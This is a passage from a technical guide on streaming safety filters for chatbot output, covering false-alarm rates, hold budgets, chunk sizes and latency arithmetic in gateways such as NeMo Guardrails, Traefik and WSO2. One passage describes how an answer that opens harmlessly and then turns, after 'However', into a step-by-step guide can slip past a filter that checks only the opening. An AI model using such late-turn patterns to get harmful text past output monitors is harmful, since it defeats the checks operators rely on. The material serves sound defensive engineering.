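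A forecast may also flag an answer that would have stayed safe. The *SingProbe Technical Report* describes an experiment in which a model completed each of 500 unfinished, still-safe answers eight times. Only 43% of the continuations became unsafe among the beginnings with the highest risk scores, compared with 12% overall. A gateway that stopped these high-risk answers would block more safe continuations than unsafe ones. Ant had taken 350 of the 500 beginnings from answers known to have turned unsafe, so the unsafe share would probably be lower on ordinary traffic.

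### Checks that cannot finish early

A filter cannot usefully apply some rules, such as a ban on false claims, to the beginning of an answer, however good its classifier is. "The landlord must repair your boiler within 24 hours" may be false until the model adds "in an emergency". The filter in *C-SafeGen* (2026) therefore waits until a claim is complete before it checks for invented facts. Even then, the check is less reliable than a check for harmful content. SingProbe ranked answers with false claims above accurate ones about 80% of the time on stored answers and 73% on answers that the model wrote during the test. It ranked unsafe answers above safe ones about 99% of the time.

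Requirements are harder to check early than bans. If phone numbers are banned, an answer can fail at the first one, and the gateway can release each clean stretch of text as it checks it. If the answer must contain at least 100 words, it can't pass until the hundredth word arrives, which takes about 2.6 seconds if the words average 1.3 tokens each. Until then the gateway has to hold everything, because the answer might end at word 60. A rule that the answer must close with an emergency number, or form a valid data file, can't be fully checked until the answer is complete.

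If a rule needs the whole answer and the hold budget is too short for that, the gateway will discard good answers every time. The operator can either set a budget long enough for the whole answer or run the rule after release and only record the result. TYPO3 runs its rejection rules after release.

An answer that begins harmlessly can also turn harmful later. Li and colleagues give the example of an answer that explains why poaching is illegal and harmful, continues with "However", and then offers a step-by-step guide. A gateway that checks only the opening would release the guide.

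### From benchmarks to live traffic

False-alarm rates depend heavily on what people ask. Qwen3Guard-Stream-8B caused wrongful refusals for 11.41% of requests that sounded dangerous. When Ant ran it on answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and general questions, it flagged about 0.06% of them. The rate for a housing association's chatbot would probably fall between the two, but we can't estimate it more precisely from these figures.

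Harm is also much rarer in most live traffic than in a benchmark. Suppose 1% of a chatbot's answers are unsafe and its filter matches SentGuard's averages, catching 90.5% of unsafe answers by the second sentence and wrongly flagging 7.41% of safe ones. Out of 10,000 answers, the filter would stop about 90 of the 100 unsafe ones early and about 730 safe ones, so roughly eight in nine stops would be mistakes.

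Ant's results show the same effect. SingProbe's F1 score averaged 0.87 on stored answers but 0.65 on newly generated ones, even though 96% of its verdicts on the new answers were correct. Unsafe answers were so rare that a few false alarms made up a large share of all alarms. A majority vote of three other classifiers determined which verdicts counted as correct, and that vote could also be wrong.

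A high F1 score also doesn't guarantee good results at the false-alarm rate an operator can accept. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares classifiers after setting each to flag no more than 5% of safe items. On users' requests, two models had F1 scores of 88.8% and 88.5%, but one caught 78.6% of the harmful requests and the other 46.6%. On answers, the model with the highest F1 score caught 93.2% of the harmful ones, while the model with the second-highest caught 48.3%.

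These scores also apply only if every verdict arrives in time. In live traffic, some checks will overrun the hold budget, so users can lose harmless answers even when the classifier has no false alarms.

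## Calculating the added delay and choosing a budget

The time a harmless answer's text normally waits in the gateway depends on the chunk size, the model's writing speed and how long a check takes. An operator can calculate this delay in advance, but needs measurements of slow cases to decide how far above it to set the budget.

### The first token's wait

Suppose the gateway checks output in chunks of c tokens and the model writes v tokens per second. D is the time from the end of a chunk to its verdict, including time in a queue. If several rules check the chunk, D runs until the last verdict the gateway needs.

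The tokens arrive 1/v seconds apart, so the last one comes c − 1 gaps after the first. The check then takes D. When the gateway releases the chunk, the age of its first token is:

hold age = (c − 1)/v + D

Time to first byte also includes the upstream's delay before it produces any text. If the upstream takes half a second to start, the model writes 50 tokens per second, and a check takes 0.1 seconds, the first 50-token chunk reaches the screen after about 1.6 seconds. If the answer is shorter than a chunk, its length replaces the chunk length c.

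### NeMo Guardrails' chunk sizes

The sample settings in NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* use chunks of 50, 200 and 300 tokens, with 200 as the default. This table shows how many seconds the first token is held if the gateway holds each chunk and a check takes 0.1 seconds.

| Chunk size | 100 tokens per second | 50 tokens per second | 20 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tokens | 0.59 | 1.08 | 2.55 |
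| 200 tokens | 2.09 | 4.08 | 10.05 |
| 300 tokens | 3.09 | 6.08 | 15.05 |

NeMo Guardrails also includes tokens from the previous chunk as context in each check, 50 by default. These tokens have already arrived, so they don't add to the time a chunk takes to fill, but the longer text may take slightly longer to check.

The "stream_first" setting determines whether the gateway holds text at all. When it is on, as it is by default, the client receives each chunk before the rules run on it. Among the samples that specify the setting, only NVIDIA's 300-token "Safety-First" sample turns it off. The 50-token "Low-Latency" sample leaves it on.

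NVIDIA's documents describe what happens when stream_first is on in two conflicting ways. In the configuration page's diagram, the gateway fills a whole chunk, sends it to the client and then checks it. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the gateway sending each token as the model generates it and collecting a copy for checking. For a 200-token chunk at 50 tokens per second, the first token would reach the client about four seconds later if the diagram is right.

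Timings in NVIDIA's *Working with Streaming Output* suggest that stream_first releases tokens immediately, without waiting for a full chunk. In 20 requests to GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, with 200-token chunks and stream_first on, the first token took 0.55 seconds on average and at most 0.93 seconds. To fill a 200-token chunk in 0.55 seconds, the model would have had to write more than 360 tokens per second. With streaming off, the average was 3.68 seconds and the slowest request took 7.42 seconds.

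These timings do not apply to a held stream, because the gateway released the text before checking it. If the gateway was already waiting for a full chunk, turning stream_first off increases the time to first token by the time the rules take to run, about 0.1 seconds in this example. If it was sending tokens immediately, the user also has to wait for the chunk to fill, so the increase is about 4.1 seconds. The configuration page describes only the first case.

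NVIDIA suggests chunks of 128 tokens for lower latency and 200 to 256 for rules that need more context, such as those that detect invented facts. At 50 tokens per second, a gateway that holds output would delay the first token by about 2.6 seconds with 128-token chunks and 5.1 seconds with 256-token chunks.

### Checking while the model writes

Later chunks wait no longer than the first if the gateway can check each chunk before the next one is full. Yu and colleagues tested this with SentGuard, their sentence-by-sentence filter, by replaying stored answers at simulated speeds of 20 to 320 tokens per second. The answers averaged 160 tokens in 16 chunks, and the simulation used SentGuard's average check time of 36 milliseconds.

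If the model pauses during every check, the 16 checks add 576 milliseconds. If it keeps writing, the filter adds 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens per second. Even at that speed, the model takes 62.5 milliseconds to write the next ten tokens, so each check finishes before the next chunk is ready. Only the last check adds time, because the model has finished writing by then.

These figures measure added completion time, or how much later the end of the answer arrives. They exclude the wait for the first chunk to fill, which adds to the time to first byte. A gateway that held the whole answer for a single check would also add just 36 milliseconds to completion, but at 20 tokens per second it would delay the first token by about eight seconds, compared with about half a second for a ten-token SentGuard chunk.

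At 320 tokens per second, ten tokens take 31.25 milliseconds to write, which is 4.75 milliseconds less than a check. Yu and colleagues calculate the total by adding this shortfall for every chunk except the last, then adding one full check:

15 × 4.75 + 36 = 107.25 milliseconds

The printed figure of 102.5 milliseconds is the result for 15 chunks instead of 16. The error is small, and overlapping the checks still adds less than a fifth of the delay that pausing adds.

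The shortfall also makes hold age grow. At 320 tokens per second, each chunk waits 4.75 milliseconds longer than the one before it, because the previous check is still running. That adds 71 milliseconds by the sixteenth chunk, and about three-quarters of a second in an answer ten times as long. If a gateway runs one check at a time and D is longer than c/v, the time a chunk takes to arrive, hold age will exceed any budget in a long enough answer. Chunks of 12 tokens would avoid this at 320 tokens per second, because they take 37.5 milliseconds to arrive, which is longer than D.

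Kavumba and colleagues make a similar comparison for StreamGuard, which scores every token. They divide the time for one check by the average time the model takes to write a token. If the ratio is below 1, the filter keeps up on average. They tested seven versions of StreamGuard on NVIDIA H100 chips, and a check took between 2.4 and 9.5 milliseconds.

| Model writing the answer | Time per token | Ratio for the fastest filter | Ratio for the slowest filter |
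|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8 ms | 0.243 | 0.969 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | 99.2 ms | 0.024 | 0.096 |

A ratio of 0.969 leaves only 0.3 milliseconds to spare per token. If better serving software raised the model's speed to 150 tokens per second while the check still took 9.5 milliseconds, the ratio would rise to about 1.4. Each token would then wait 2.8 milliseconds longer than the one before, and a one-second budget would run out after about 350 tokens. To keep up, the filter would have to run faster or check several waiting tokens in one pass.

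Kavumba and colleagues started timing after 1,024 tokens of text, so their results exclude the time the filter takes to process the user's question. An operator needs to measure that time separately because it can delay the first release. The filter can do some of this processing while the upstream model is preparing its first token.

### From a budget to a chunk size

Rearranging the formula gives the largest chunk that fits a hold budget of B seconds:

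c ≤ 1 + v(B − D)

With a one-second budget, 50 tokens per second and checks that take 0.1 seconds, the filter can hold at most 46 tokens before checking them. The last token arrives 0.9 seconds after the first, and the verdict comes 0.1 seconds later, exactly at the deadline.

Chunk size also has a minimum. If the gateway runs one check at a time, a chunk needs at least vD tokens for the checks to keep up, which is five tokens here. Slower checks raise the minimum and lower the maximum. At 0.6 seconds per check, chunks would need at least 30 tokens to keep up but no more than 21 to meet the deadline, so no chunk size would work. In general, a check can take only about half the budget unless the gateway runs several at once.

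The 46-token maximum leaves no room for variation. If a check takes 0.11 seconds instead of 0.1, the stream ends. If the model slows to 20 tokens per second, the chunk takes 2.25 seconds to fill, so the deadline passes before the gateway has requested a verdict. Any answer of 46 tokens or more would fail, even a harmless one.

The operator could choose a smaller chunk for the slowest expected speed. At 20 tokens per second, the limit is 19 tokens. But the gateway would then use 19-token chunks even when the model is fast, which gives the classifier less new text than the budget allows.

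A better remedy is to submit a partial chunk early, as the gateway can when an upstream stalls. Here the gateway starts a check when it has 46 tokens or when the oldest unsubmitted token is 0.9 seconds old, whichever comes first. It still submits 46 tokens at a speed of 50 tokens per second, but only 19 at 20 tokens per second.

OxideShield runs a check after two seconds or 500 characters (about 100 tokens), whichever comes first. At 50 tokens per second, 100 tokens take about two seconds to arrive, so the time limit matters mainly when the model is slower. At 20 tokens per second, the time limit would trigger a check after about 40 tokens. A fail-closed gateway could use both triggers, but it would have to hold the text between checks, which OxideShield's sample code does not do.

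With a one-second budget, the interval has to be shorter than OxideShield's default and leave time for a slow check. To allow for checks of up to 0.4 seconds, the gateway must submit text within 0.6 seconds. That gives the classifier 31 tokens at 50 tokens per second, or 13 tokens at 20 per second. At the slower speed, a 160-token answer then needs 13 checks, compared with four for 46-token chunks. The extra checks cost money and add load to the checking service, which can slow the checks down.

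### Setting the budget above the slow cases

Chunk size and check time determine the usual wait, while the budget determines how long a hold can last before the user loses the answer. Raising the budget from two seconds to four doesn't delay a chunk that normally clears in 0.6 seconds. The operator can therefore choose a chunk size that starts output quickly and set the budget well above the usual hold age.

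The average is a poor basis for choosing a latency budget. In NVIDIA's 20 requests with streaming off, the mean was close to the median, so a limit set at the mean would have stopped about half the requests. Some waits can also be very long even when the median is low. *Facilitating the Integration of LLMs Into Online Experiments With Simple Chat* (2025) reports timings for streamed replies from GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in a web chat. Across the test conditions, the median time to the first characters ranged from 0.55 to 2.04 seconds. The 95th percentile, which one request in 20 exceeded, ranged from 0.67 to 20.30 seconds.

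The hold budget excludes the wait for the upstream's first token. But if a rule calls a hosted language model to get a verdict, D can include similar delays.

The best measurement is the hold age at each release, recorded before the operator enforces a budget. It includes the combined delay from slow generation, queues and slow checks. Adding the 99th percentiles of fill time and check time does not generally give the 99th percentile of hold age, because long fill times and long check times may rarely occur together, or may have a common cause.

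Each answer also gives the gateway several chances to exceed the budget. If each of n holds has an independent chance p of exceeding it, the share of streams that end is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Chance of exceeding the budget per hold | 4 holds | 16 holds | 100 holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.4% | 1.6% | 9.5% |
| 1% | 3.9% | 14.9% | 63.4% |

A budget at the 99th percentile of hold age would end about one in seven answers with 16 holds, and long answers would be affected most. To end no more than 1% of 16-hold answers, the operator needs a budget that only about 0.06% of holds exceed. A sample of 10,000 holds would contain about six holds that long, so estimating this limit takes a lot of traffic.

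Slow holds are rarely independent. If the 16 holds in an answer were either all slow or all fast, a 0.1% chance per hold of being slow would end 0.1% of streams instead of 1.6%, but the failures would be concentrated in time. With a two-second budget, a checking service that stalls for 86 seconds a day, or 0.1% of the time, could end nearly every answer in progress during the stall.

*Worth the Wait?* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes a programming fault in the server for compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. The fault let one slow model provider hold up every other visitor's request. A gateway with the same fault could delay verdicts, releases and even its own hold timers. Chen, Zhu and Zheng also found that when a model was slow for other visitors on a given day, it was usually slow for the next visitor too.

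The operator should examine busy periods separately instead of relying on a monthly percentile. A longer budget can absorb a brief queue but does little against a stall of a minute or more, which calls for spare checking capacity or a second service.

### How long users will wait

Users' patience sets an upper limit on the budget, but recent studies differ on what that limit is. In *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026) gave 240 people writing or advice tasks with a GPT-4o assistant. Their server buffered each answer so that the first token appeared after about 2, 9 or 20 seconds, then released the text at 25 tokens per second. Each participant experienced only one delay.

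About a quarter of the participants noticed the two-second delay, two-thirds the nine-second delay and four-fifths the 20-second delay. The longer waits did not make people send fewer prompts or report significantly more frustration. Participants rated answers more thoughtful after nine or 20 seconds (about 6.1 out of 7) than after two (5.8), and some assumed the assistant was thinking. They also rated answers slightly more useful after nine seconds than after two.

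This only weakly supports a long budget. The participants were paid to finish their tasks, which gave them a reason to stay that a tenant with a broken boiler doesn't have. Some of those who noticed a delay suspected a technical fault, especially after the longest waits.

Raters were less patient in an experiment reported in *QoNext* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025). More than 70 people judged short answers that paused for three, five or seven seconds, either at the start or partway through. Most tolerated three seconds, but satisfaction fell clearly at five and seven. Pauses a quarter or three-quarters of the way through lowered ratings slightly more than pauses halfway through, although position mattered less than length. Accuracy had the greatest effect on the overall score.

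Differences in experimental design may explain much of the disagreement. Guo and colleagues showed each person many answers with different speeds and pauses and asked them to rate responsiveness, which draws attention to delay. Tan and colleagues' participants had no faster version for comparison. Regular chatbot users probably fall between the two groups, because they know how fast the chatbot usually is but are not using it to rate its speed.

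Chen and colleagues measured what people did rather than how they rated the wait. In 324,029 conversations on compar:IA, doubling the time to complete the first answers reduced the chance of a follow-up question by about 1.3 percentage points, from a base of 23.1%. Nearly all the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations, where typical waits were about one to two minutes. In the rest, typical waits ranged from 10 to 40 seconds, and differences in wait had little effect. Text was usually appearing on the screen for part of these waits, so the results do not show that people will watch a blank screen for 40 seconds.

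Chen and colleagues also found a possible drawback to holding the whole answer. For some repeated questions, compar:IA randomly chose between generating a new answer and showing a stored one, which typically appeared within 0.3 seconds. When the same text appeared gradually, it won 57% of the votes that picked a winner, compared with 29% when it appeared almost at once. Voters also called the near-instant version superficial or incorrect more often. Held answers appear after a wait, so the effect may differ for them. An operator who wants to reveal the text gradually should do so in the client, because cleared text continues to age while it stays in the gateway.

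None of these experiments ended an answer with an error, so they cannot show whether users would rather wait another two seconds or lose the answer. For an ordinary chatbot, a reasonable starting point is a typical hold of at most about a second and a budget of three to five seconds. The operator should then adjust the budget using measured hold ages. If too many holds exceed five seconds, smaller chunks or faster checks are usually better than a much longer budget.

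### Reading time after the first release

Once text is on the screen, the user can read it during the next check. *The Cognitive Cost of LLM Writing* (2026) gives a predicted reading time of about 233 milliseconds per word for model-written text. At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 5.6 tokens per second, roughly a ninth of the speed of a model that generates 50 tokens per second.

A 46-token chunk therefore takes about eight seconds to read, and the next chunk normally appears 0.92 seconds after it. If the check on the next chunk takes three seconds instead of 0.1, that chunk appears about 3.8 seconds after the first. The user would still be less than halfway through reading the first chunk.

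Some model server designs rely on this slack. The quality score in *TokenFlow* (2025) penalizes the initial wait and any later stall in which the reader runs out of text. *Andes* (2024) similarly assumes that delivering text more slowly than the user reads harms the experience, but delivering it faster does not improve it.

Guo and colleagues' results suggest that people also notice how text arrives. Ratings fell sharply when answers appeared at 10 tokens per second, even though that is nearly twice the predicted reading speed. People may skim ahead or become impatient when the text pauses. Reading time can therefore justify a somewhat longer budget after the first release, but not one that uses all eight seconds.

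The gateway can apply one budget until it releases its first byte and another to text that arrives afterward. A budget of three seconds for the opening and five for later text would give slow checks more time without extending the user's wait at a blank screen. When a program processes the answer, no one is reading earlier text during the delay, so the operator should base the budget on the deadline for the program's task.

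### Different budgets for different risks

In a fail-closed filter, the length of the budget affects neither how much unchecked text is released nor how strict the rules are. Risk affects the budget indirectly, because a more serious risk may justify a slower classifier or a larger chunk. In a fail-open filter, a shorter budget reduces protection because more text gets through before its check finishes.

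The housing association could use two settings. For general advice, the gateway might submit text for checking after half a second, when it holds 26 tokens at a rate of 50 tokens per second. If a check usually takes 0.1 seconds, the first text usually waits 0.6 seconds. If 99.9% of checks finish within 1.2 seconds, almost all holds last at most 1.7 seconds, so a two-second budget leaves a small margin.

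Answers that draw on staff documents are more likely to reveal private data. For these, the gateway might use 100-token chunks and a more thorough check that usually takes half a second, so the first text waits about 2.5 seconds. If 99.9% of these checks finish within 1.5 seconds, a four-second budget covers nearly all holds at normal speed. The gateway also needs to submit partial chunks after 2.5 seconds, because at 20 tokens per second, 100 tokens would take almost five seconds to arrive.

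The gateway should choose the setting before the first byte arrives. It can base this choice on the type of request, the documents the model may read or a risk score for the user's question. If a later warning moves the stream to the stricter setting, the new budget should apply only to text that arrives after the change. Otherwise, repeated warnings could keep postponing the deadline for text the gateway already holds.

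## Combining the budgets of several rules

A gateway often runs several rules on the same answer, and each rule may have its own hold budget. One team might allow half a second for a rule against leaked passwords, while another allows five seconds for a classifier. The held text has only one hold age, so the gateway has to combine the budgets into a single limit.

The strictest method is to take the smallest. If the blocking rules, meaning those that can stop an answer, have budgets B₁ to Bₙ, the budget for the stream is:

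B = min(B₁, B₂, …, Bₙ)

When several rules apply, the combined budget is the smallest of their budgets. Text that leaves the gateway within that budget also meets every other declared limit, while any longer budget would allow text to be held past the strictest limit. The order of the rules makes no difference. Adding a rule can shorten the combined budget but never lengthen it, so a new rule cannot weaken a limit that another team relies on.

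Each rule has its own cleared position, and the gateway can release text only up to the earliest of them. Suppose 120 tokens have arrived. A secrets rule has cleared the first 110, a sentence filter the first 100 and a classifier the first 60, so the gateway can release 60. If the classifier then clears the other 60, the release position moves to 100, the sentence filter's cleared position. The rules can therefore work in chunks of different sizes.

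### Deadlines in gRPC and Go

Programmers already combine time limits this way when one server calls another. gRPC is a widely used framework for such calls. In an example from gRPC's *Deadlines*, a client gives a server two seconds to answer. The server spends half a second on the request, then asks a billing server for data and gives it the remaining 1.5 seconds. gRPC sends the time remaining instead of a clock time because the clocks on the two machines may differ.

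Two limits can also apply to the same call, one recommended by the service provider and one set by the application. The version of gRPC (2017) for the Go programming language uses the shorter of the two. The Java version has a method that returns the earlier of two deadlines. The standard library of Go (2014) lets a program derive a new deadline from an existing one, but the new deadline has no effect if the existing one is earlier.

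A gateway can limit each check to the time left in the hold budget. If the budget is 500 milliseconds and a chunk takes 380 milliseconds to fill, the check gets the remaining 120, even if its own timeout is five seconds.

Unlike a gRPC deadline, which stays fixed for the whole call, a hold deadline moves each time the gateway releases text. In Go, a derived deadline cannot be later than the one it came from, so the gateway should derive each check's deadline from the overall limit on the request. If it derived the second check's deadline from the first's, the second chunk could run out of time before it filled.

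### How a fast rule can make a slow one impossible

The minimum has one main fault. Suppose the model writes 50 tokens per second, the secrets rule has a budget of 500 milliseconds, and the classifier has a budget of five seconds. The classifier checks 200 tokens at a time and takes 100 milliseconds per check. By the delay formula, its first chunk needs about 4.1 seconds, which is within its own budget.

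With both rules on, the budget is 500 milliseconds. The gateway ends the stream when about 25 of the 200 tokens have arrived, before the classifier has started. Answers of up to 21 tokens survive because they finish early enough for the gateway to check them as a last, partial chunk. Every longer answer fails, even if it is harmless, although each rule works when the operator tests it alone.

One remedy is to use smaller chunks. The table below adds the sentence filter and uses assumed times of 1 ms for the secrets check, 36 ms for the sentence filter and 100 ms for the classifier. All three rules check the same chunks.

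| Arrangement | Time to fill | Time to check | Hold age | Within 500 ms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200-token chunks, checks in parallel | 3,980 ms | 100 ms | 4,080 ms | No |
| 20-token chunks, checks in parallel | 380 ms | 100 ms | 480 ms | Yes |
| 20-token chunks, checks in series | 380 ms | 137 ms | 517 ms | No |

With the smaller chunk, the classifier runs ten times as often. It may also be less accurate on 20-token chunks than on 200-token chunks, so the operator should measure its accuracy again.

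The secrets check takes one millisecond, so its team may have meant the rule's 500-millisecond budget as a generous limit on the check itself. That would make it a check timeout, which doesn't belong in the minimum. A true hold budget has a reason outside the rule, such as a half-second limit on a voice assistant's silence. If no such reason exists, the operator can remove the secrets rule's budget and keep the 200-token chunks.

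### Parallel checks in Traefik and LangWatch

Traefik Labs sells a gateway that can run several checks, called guards, in parallel. According to the company's *Parallel LLM Guard*, this takes as long as the slowest guard, whereas running separate guards in series takes the sum of their times. When one guard blocks or returns an error, the gateway cancels the others. *From Regex to GPU* (2026), also from Traefik Labs, gives typical times of less than a millisecond for pattern matching and about 200 milliseconds for Microsoft's Presidio, which finds personal data. It also reports that three NVIDIA safety models take at least 180 to 350 milliseconds in series, but no more than about 200 in parallel, which is the minimum time for the slowest model.

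Parallel checks save little time on answers, though, because Traefik's gateway buffers the complete answer before any response guard runs. At 50 tokens per second, buffering a 400-token answer takes about eight seconds, so running the NVIDIA models in parallel would deliver it after about 8.2 seconds instead of 8.3.

LangWatch's gateway also runs its rules in parallel and waits for the slowest, but its *Guardrails* gives a default limit of eight checks at a time. If nine rules each took 100 milliseconds, the ninth would wait for another to finish, and all nine would take 200 milliseconds. A 20-token chunk would then need 580 milliseconds and miss the 500-millisecond budget.

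Some rules have to run in series because they change the text. If the secrets rule masks a password, the classifier may need to read the masked version. When several rules rewrite a complete response, LangWatch applies them in the order the operator configured, and each rule works on the previous rule's result. Their order can change the final text but not the minimum budget. A rule only has to wait for the rules it depends on. In the three-rule example, the gateway could mask each chunk first and then run the other two checks in parallel, which takes 481 milliseconds if no secret continues into the next chunk.

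### WSO2's all-or-nothing streaming

WSO2's API gateway runs its rules, called policies, in series, so each policy receives the previous one's output. WSO2's *Policy execution order* explains that the gateway reverses the order for responses, so the last policy in the list processes the text first.

The gateway streams an answer only if every policy that reads the response can work on chunks. If one policy needs the complete answer, the gateway buffers everything, runs all the policies and sends the result in one piece, according to WSO2's *Stream responses*. This applies to policies that an administrator attaches for the whole organization as well as those that a developer attaches to one application. An administrator who adds a policy that needs the complete answer can therefore turn off streaming in applications whose developers changed nothing. Apigee, Google's API management product,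 behaves similarly. Google Cloud's *Antipattern* warns that reading the content of a streamed response makes the gateway buffer again.

A policy that needs the complete answer treats the whole answer as one chunk. WSO2's users still get a correct answer, but they get it later. With a 500-millisecond hold budget, the same policy would cut off every answer longer than about 25 tokens.

Some policies need only the beginning of a response, and WSO2 calls these gating policies. For example, a rule that requires at least three sentences cannot be checked against the first sentence alone. The gateway holds text until it has enough to check the rule, releases that text, and then handles each later chunk as it arrives. The user waits at the start, but not for the whole answer.

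Developers need to choose the amount to hold carefully, because a byte count may include formatting as well as text. One example in WSO2's *Writing a Custom Policy for the Self-Hosted Gateway* waits for 512 bytes. This appears to include the formatting around each token, since another example searches the same data for the blank line that ends an event. At about 150 bytes per event, the policy would have only four tokens to inspect, which arrive within 60 milliseconds. A developer who wanted 512 bytes of text would need to wait for about 128 tokens, or 2.5 seconds.

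When several policies are gating, the gateway keeps accumulating data while any of them needs more, which has the same effect as the joint release position. *Add Policy Engine changes to support alpha2 interfaces and streaming* (Jayasekera, 2026) describes the code and gives a fixed limit of 10 MB, after which the gateway runs the policies on whatever it has accumulated. At 150 bytes per event and 50 events per second, the gateway would reach that limit in about 22 minutes.

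WSO2's time limits would end the wait sooner. The sample settings in WSO2's *Tune the gateway for AI traffic* allow 30 seconds for one policy and five minutes for the complete request. WSO2 tells operators to keep the policy limit below the request limit, which nests the limits much as gRPC does. But neither limit measures how long text has been held, so a gating policy that never gets enough text could hold the beginning of an answer for up to five minutes.

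### A test for impossible combinations

Operators should find out about conflicts between rules when they load the configuration, before any user loses an answer. The gRPC guide warns that a server can waste resources on calls whose deadlines are too short to meet. A hold budget that is impossible to meet also wastes computation, because the upstream model generates text that the gateway then discards.

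A set of rules can work only if the longest time any rule needs is no greater than the shortest budget. For rules that run in parallel, the time each one needs is:

need = (c + h − 1)/v + D

As before, c is the chunk size in tokens, v is the writing speed and D is the time a check takes. The new term, h, is the number of tokens that the rule holds back after each check in case they are the start of a match.

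The three-rule example left out this tail. If the secrets rule holds back ten tokens and checks 20 at a time, it needs 581 milliseconds and exceeds its own budget. If it checks after every token, it needs 201 milliseconds, and the classifier's 480 milliseconds is again the longest delay. But a classifier that has to read the masked text must also wait for the tail and would need 681 milliseconds, so that arrangement fails.

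The gateway can run this test on every route, meaning each address or application for which it has separate settings:

```
for each route:
    rules = every blocking rule active on the route
    B = smallest of the gateway-wide budget and the rules' budgets
    for each rule in rules:
        need = (chunk + tail - 1) / slowest speed + slow check time
        if need > B: reject
        if usual check time > chunk / fastest speed: reject
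```

If the checks run in series, the budget includes their total time instead of the time for one check. For a rule that needs the complete answer, the chunk is the longest answer the route allows.

The last line tests whether the rule can keep up with the model. Kavumba and colleagues point out that when a filter is slower than the model, text reaches the user at roughly the filter's speed after the initial wait. With several rules, the slowest one sets that speed.

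One condition sets a minimum speed for the model and the other a maximum, because a slow model takes longer to fill a chunk and a fast one leaves less time between chunks. With 20-token chunks and 100-millisecond checks, the classifier meets the 500-millisecond budget only if the model writes at least 47.5 tokens per second, and it keeps up only if the model writes no more than 200. A model that sometimes drops to 20 tokens per second would exceed the budget at those times.

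The gateway can solve the first problem by submitting partial chunks early. At 20 tokens per second, it could submit nine tokens after 400 milliseconds and still leave 100 milliseconds for the check. The test should then use the smallest amount of text the rule can judge reliably instead of the full chunk. If the classifier needs at least 15 tokens, the combination is still impossible at that speed.

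The time budgeted for checks must also allow for slow cases. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes a filter for AI agents that gives its verdict in a single token, which keeps checks short. At loads of 5 to 50 requests per second, its median time was 19 to 25 milliseconds, and its 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds. If three independent checks with these timings ran on every chunk, at least one would exceed its 90th percentile on about 27% of chunks.

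A 90th percentile is therefore far too low for the test. Even if three rules each have an independent 0.1% chance of overrunning on any chunk, a 16-chunk answer has a 4.7% chance of ending early, compared with 1.6% for one rule.

If the test fails, the gateway should keep the previous configuration and name both rules in the error, for example "classifier needs 4,080 ms; secrets allows 500 ms". It should not automatically lengthen the budget or switch off a rule, since either could break a limit that someone set on purpose. According to Jayasekera, WSO2's gateway already checks whether a route can stream, and does so when it assembles the policies. A time test could run at the same point.

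### Missing budgets, monitor-only rules and routes

Some rules will have no budget. When only one of two limits exists, gRPC uses that one, and when neither exists, the call has no deadline and can wait forever. A fail-closed gateway can also use the only limit that exists, but it needs a gateway-wide budget for when no rule has one. If the gateway always includes this budget when taking the minimum, it can safely ignore missing values.

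In LANCOM's web proxy, a limit of zero means an unlimited wait. A gateway that used this convention and then applied the smallest limit among its rules would end every stream immediately, so it should either reject zero or treat it as missing.

A monitor-only rule cannot stop an answer, so neither its budget nor its cleared position should count. The gateway sends it a copy of the text and does not wait for it. Traefik's guards can have "trace conditions", which only record a match. But Traefik Labs describes buffering the answer for every response guard and failing the request if any guard returns an error, so a guard that only records matches can apparently still delay an answer or cause it to fail. When an operator changes a rule from monitoring to blocking, the gateway should rerun the configuration test, because the rule now counts toward the minimum.

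Rules that apply only to some routes should affect the budget only on those routes. If the housing association uses the secrets rule only for answers based on staff documents, that rule's 500 milliseconds should not shorten the budget for general advice. The test still has to include rules from every level. On a gateway like WSO2's, an administrator's short budget could leave too little time for a developer's slower rule, so every affected route should be tested again after a change at either level.

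### Rules that start during an answer

Rules can change while an answer is streaming. LangWatch says its gateway picks up rule changes within 30 seconds, and some answers take longer than that to write. The simplest policy is for each stream to keep the rules it started with.

Sometimes a rule has to start partway through an answer, such as when a risk score rises. The new rule should check everything the gateway still holds, but it cannot recall text that has already been sent. A rule that needs the complete answer therefore starts too late to prevent part of it from appearing. Jayasekera lists the inability to fall back from streaming to buffering mid-answer as a limitation of WSO2's design.

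The new rule's budget, like any changed budget, should apply only to text that arrives after the switch. Suppose the current budget is two seconds, and the oldest held token is 600 milliseconds old when the gateway starts a rule with a 500-millisecond budget. That token keeps its two-second deadline, because the shorter budget would end the stream immediately.

After a change of budget, the gateway must set its timer to the earliest deadline of any held text, which may not be that of the oldest text. For example, if the next token arrives 20 milliseconds after the switch, its deadline is 520 milliseconds after the switch, while the oldest token's is 1.4 seconds after it. Because text leaves in order, the older text also has to leave within 520 milliseconds. When a rule stops partway through, text that has already arrived should keep its deadline, so that switching rules off and on cannot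 prolong a hold.

### Other ways to combine budgets

Taking the longest budget would solve the original conflict, because the classifier would have five seconds and need only 4.1. But text would wait about eight times as long as the secrets rule allows. Adding a rule with a 60-second budget would also lengthen the limit for every other rule. The longest value makes sense only if the numbers describe how much time each rule needs. The configuration test uses it that way when it compares the longest need with the shortest limit.

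An operator could also rank the rules and use the budget of the highest-ranked one. Existing products use precedence for settings. An example in gRPC's *Service Config* sets a one-second timeout for all methods and overrides it with two seconds for one method, and WSO2 lets individual applications override a route's timeouts. Precedence is a good way to decide which setting supplies a rule's budget but a poor way to combine active rules, because a high-ranking rule with a long budget would override a stricter limit below it, and reordering the list could change how long users wait.

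A third method gives each rule its own clock, which measures the age of the oldest text that the rule has not yet cleared. With a ten-token tail, the secrets rule clears text in about 200 milliseconds, and the classifier clears its first 200-token chunk in 4.1 seconds. Neither exceeds its own limit, so the original settings still work. The operator can also see which rule is slow. But the user waits four seconds, and in general text can wait as long as the longest budget, so separate clocks are useful alongside a hold budget but can't replace one.

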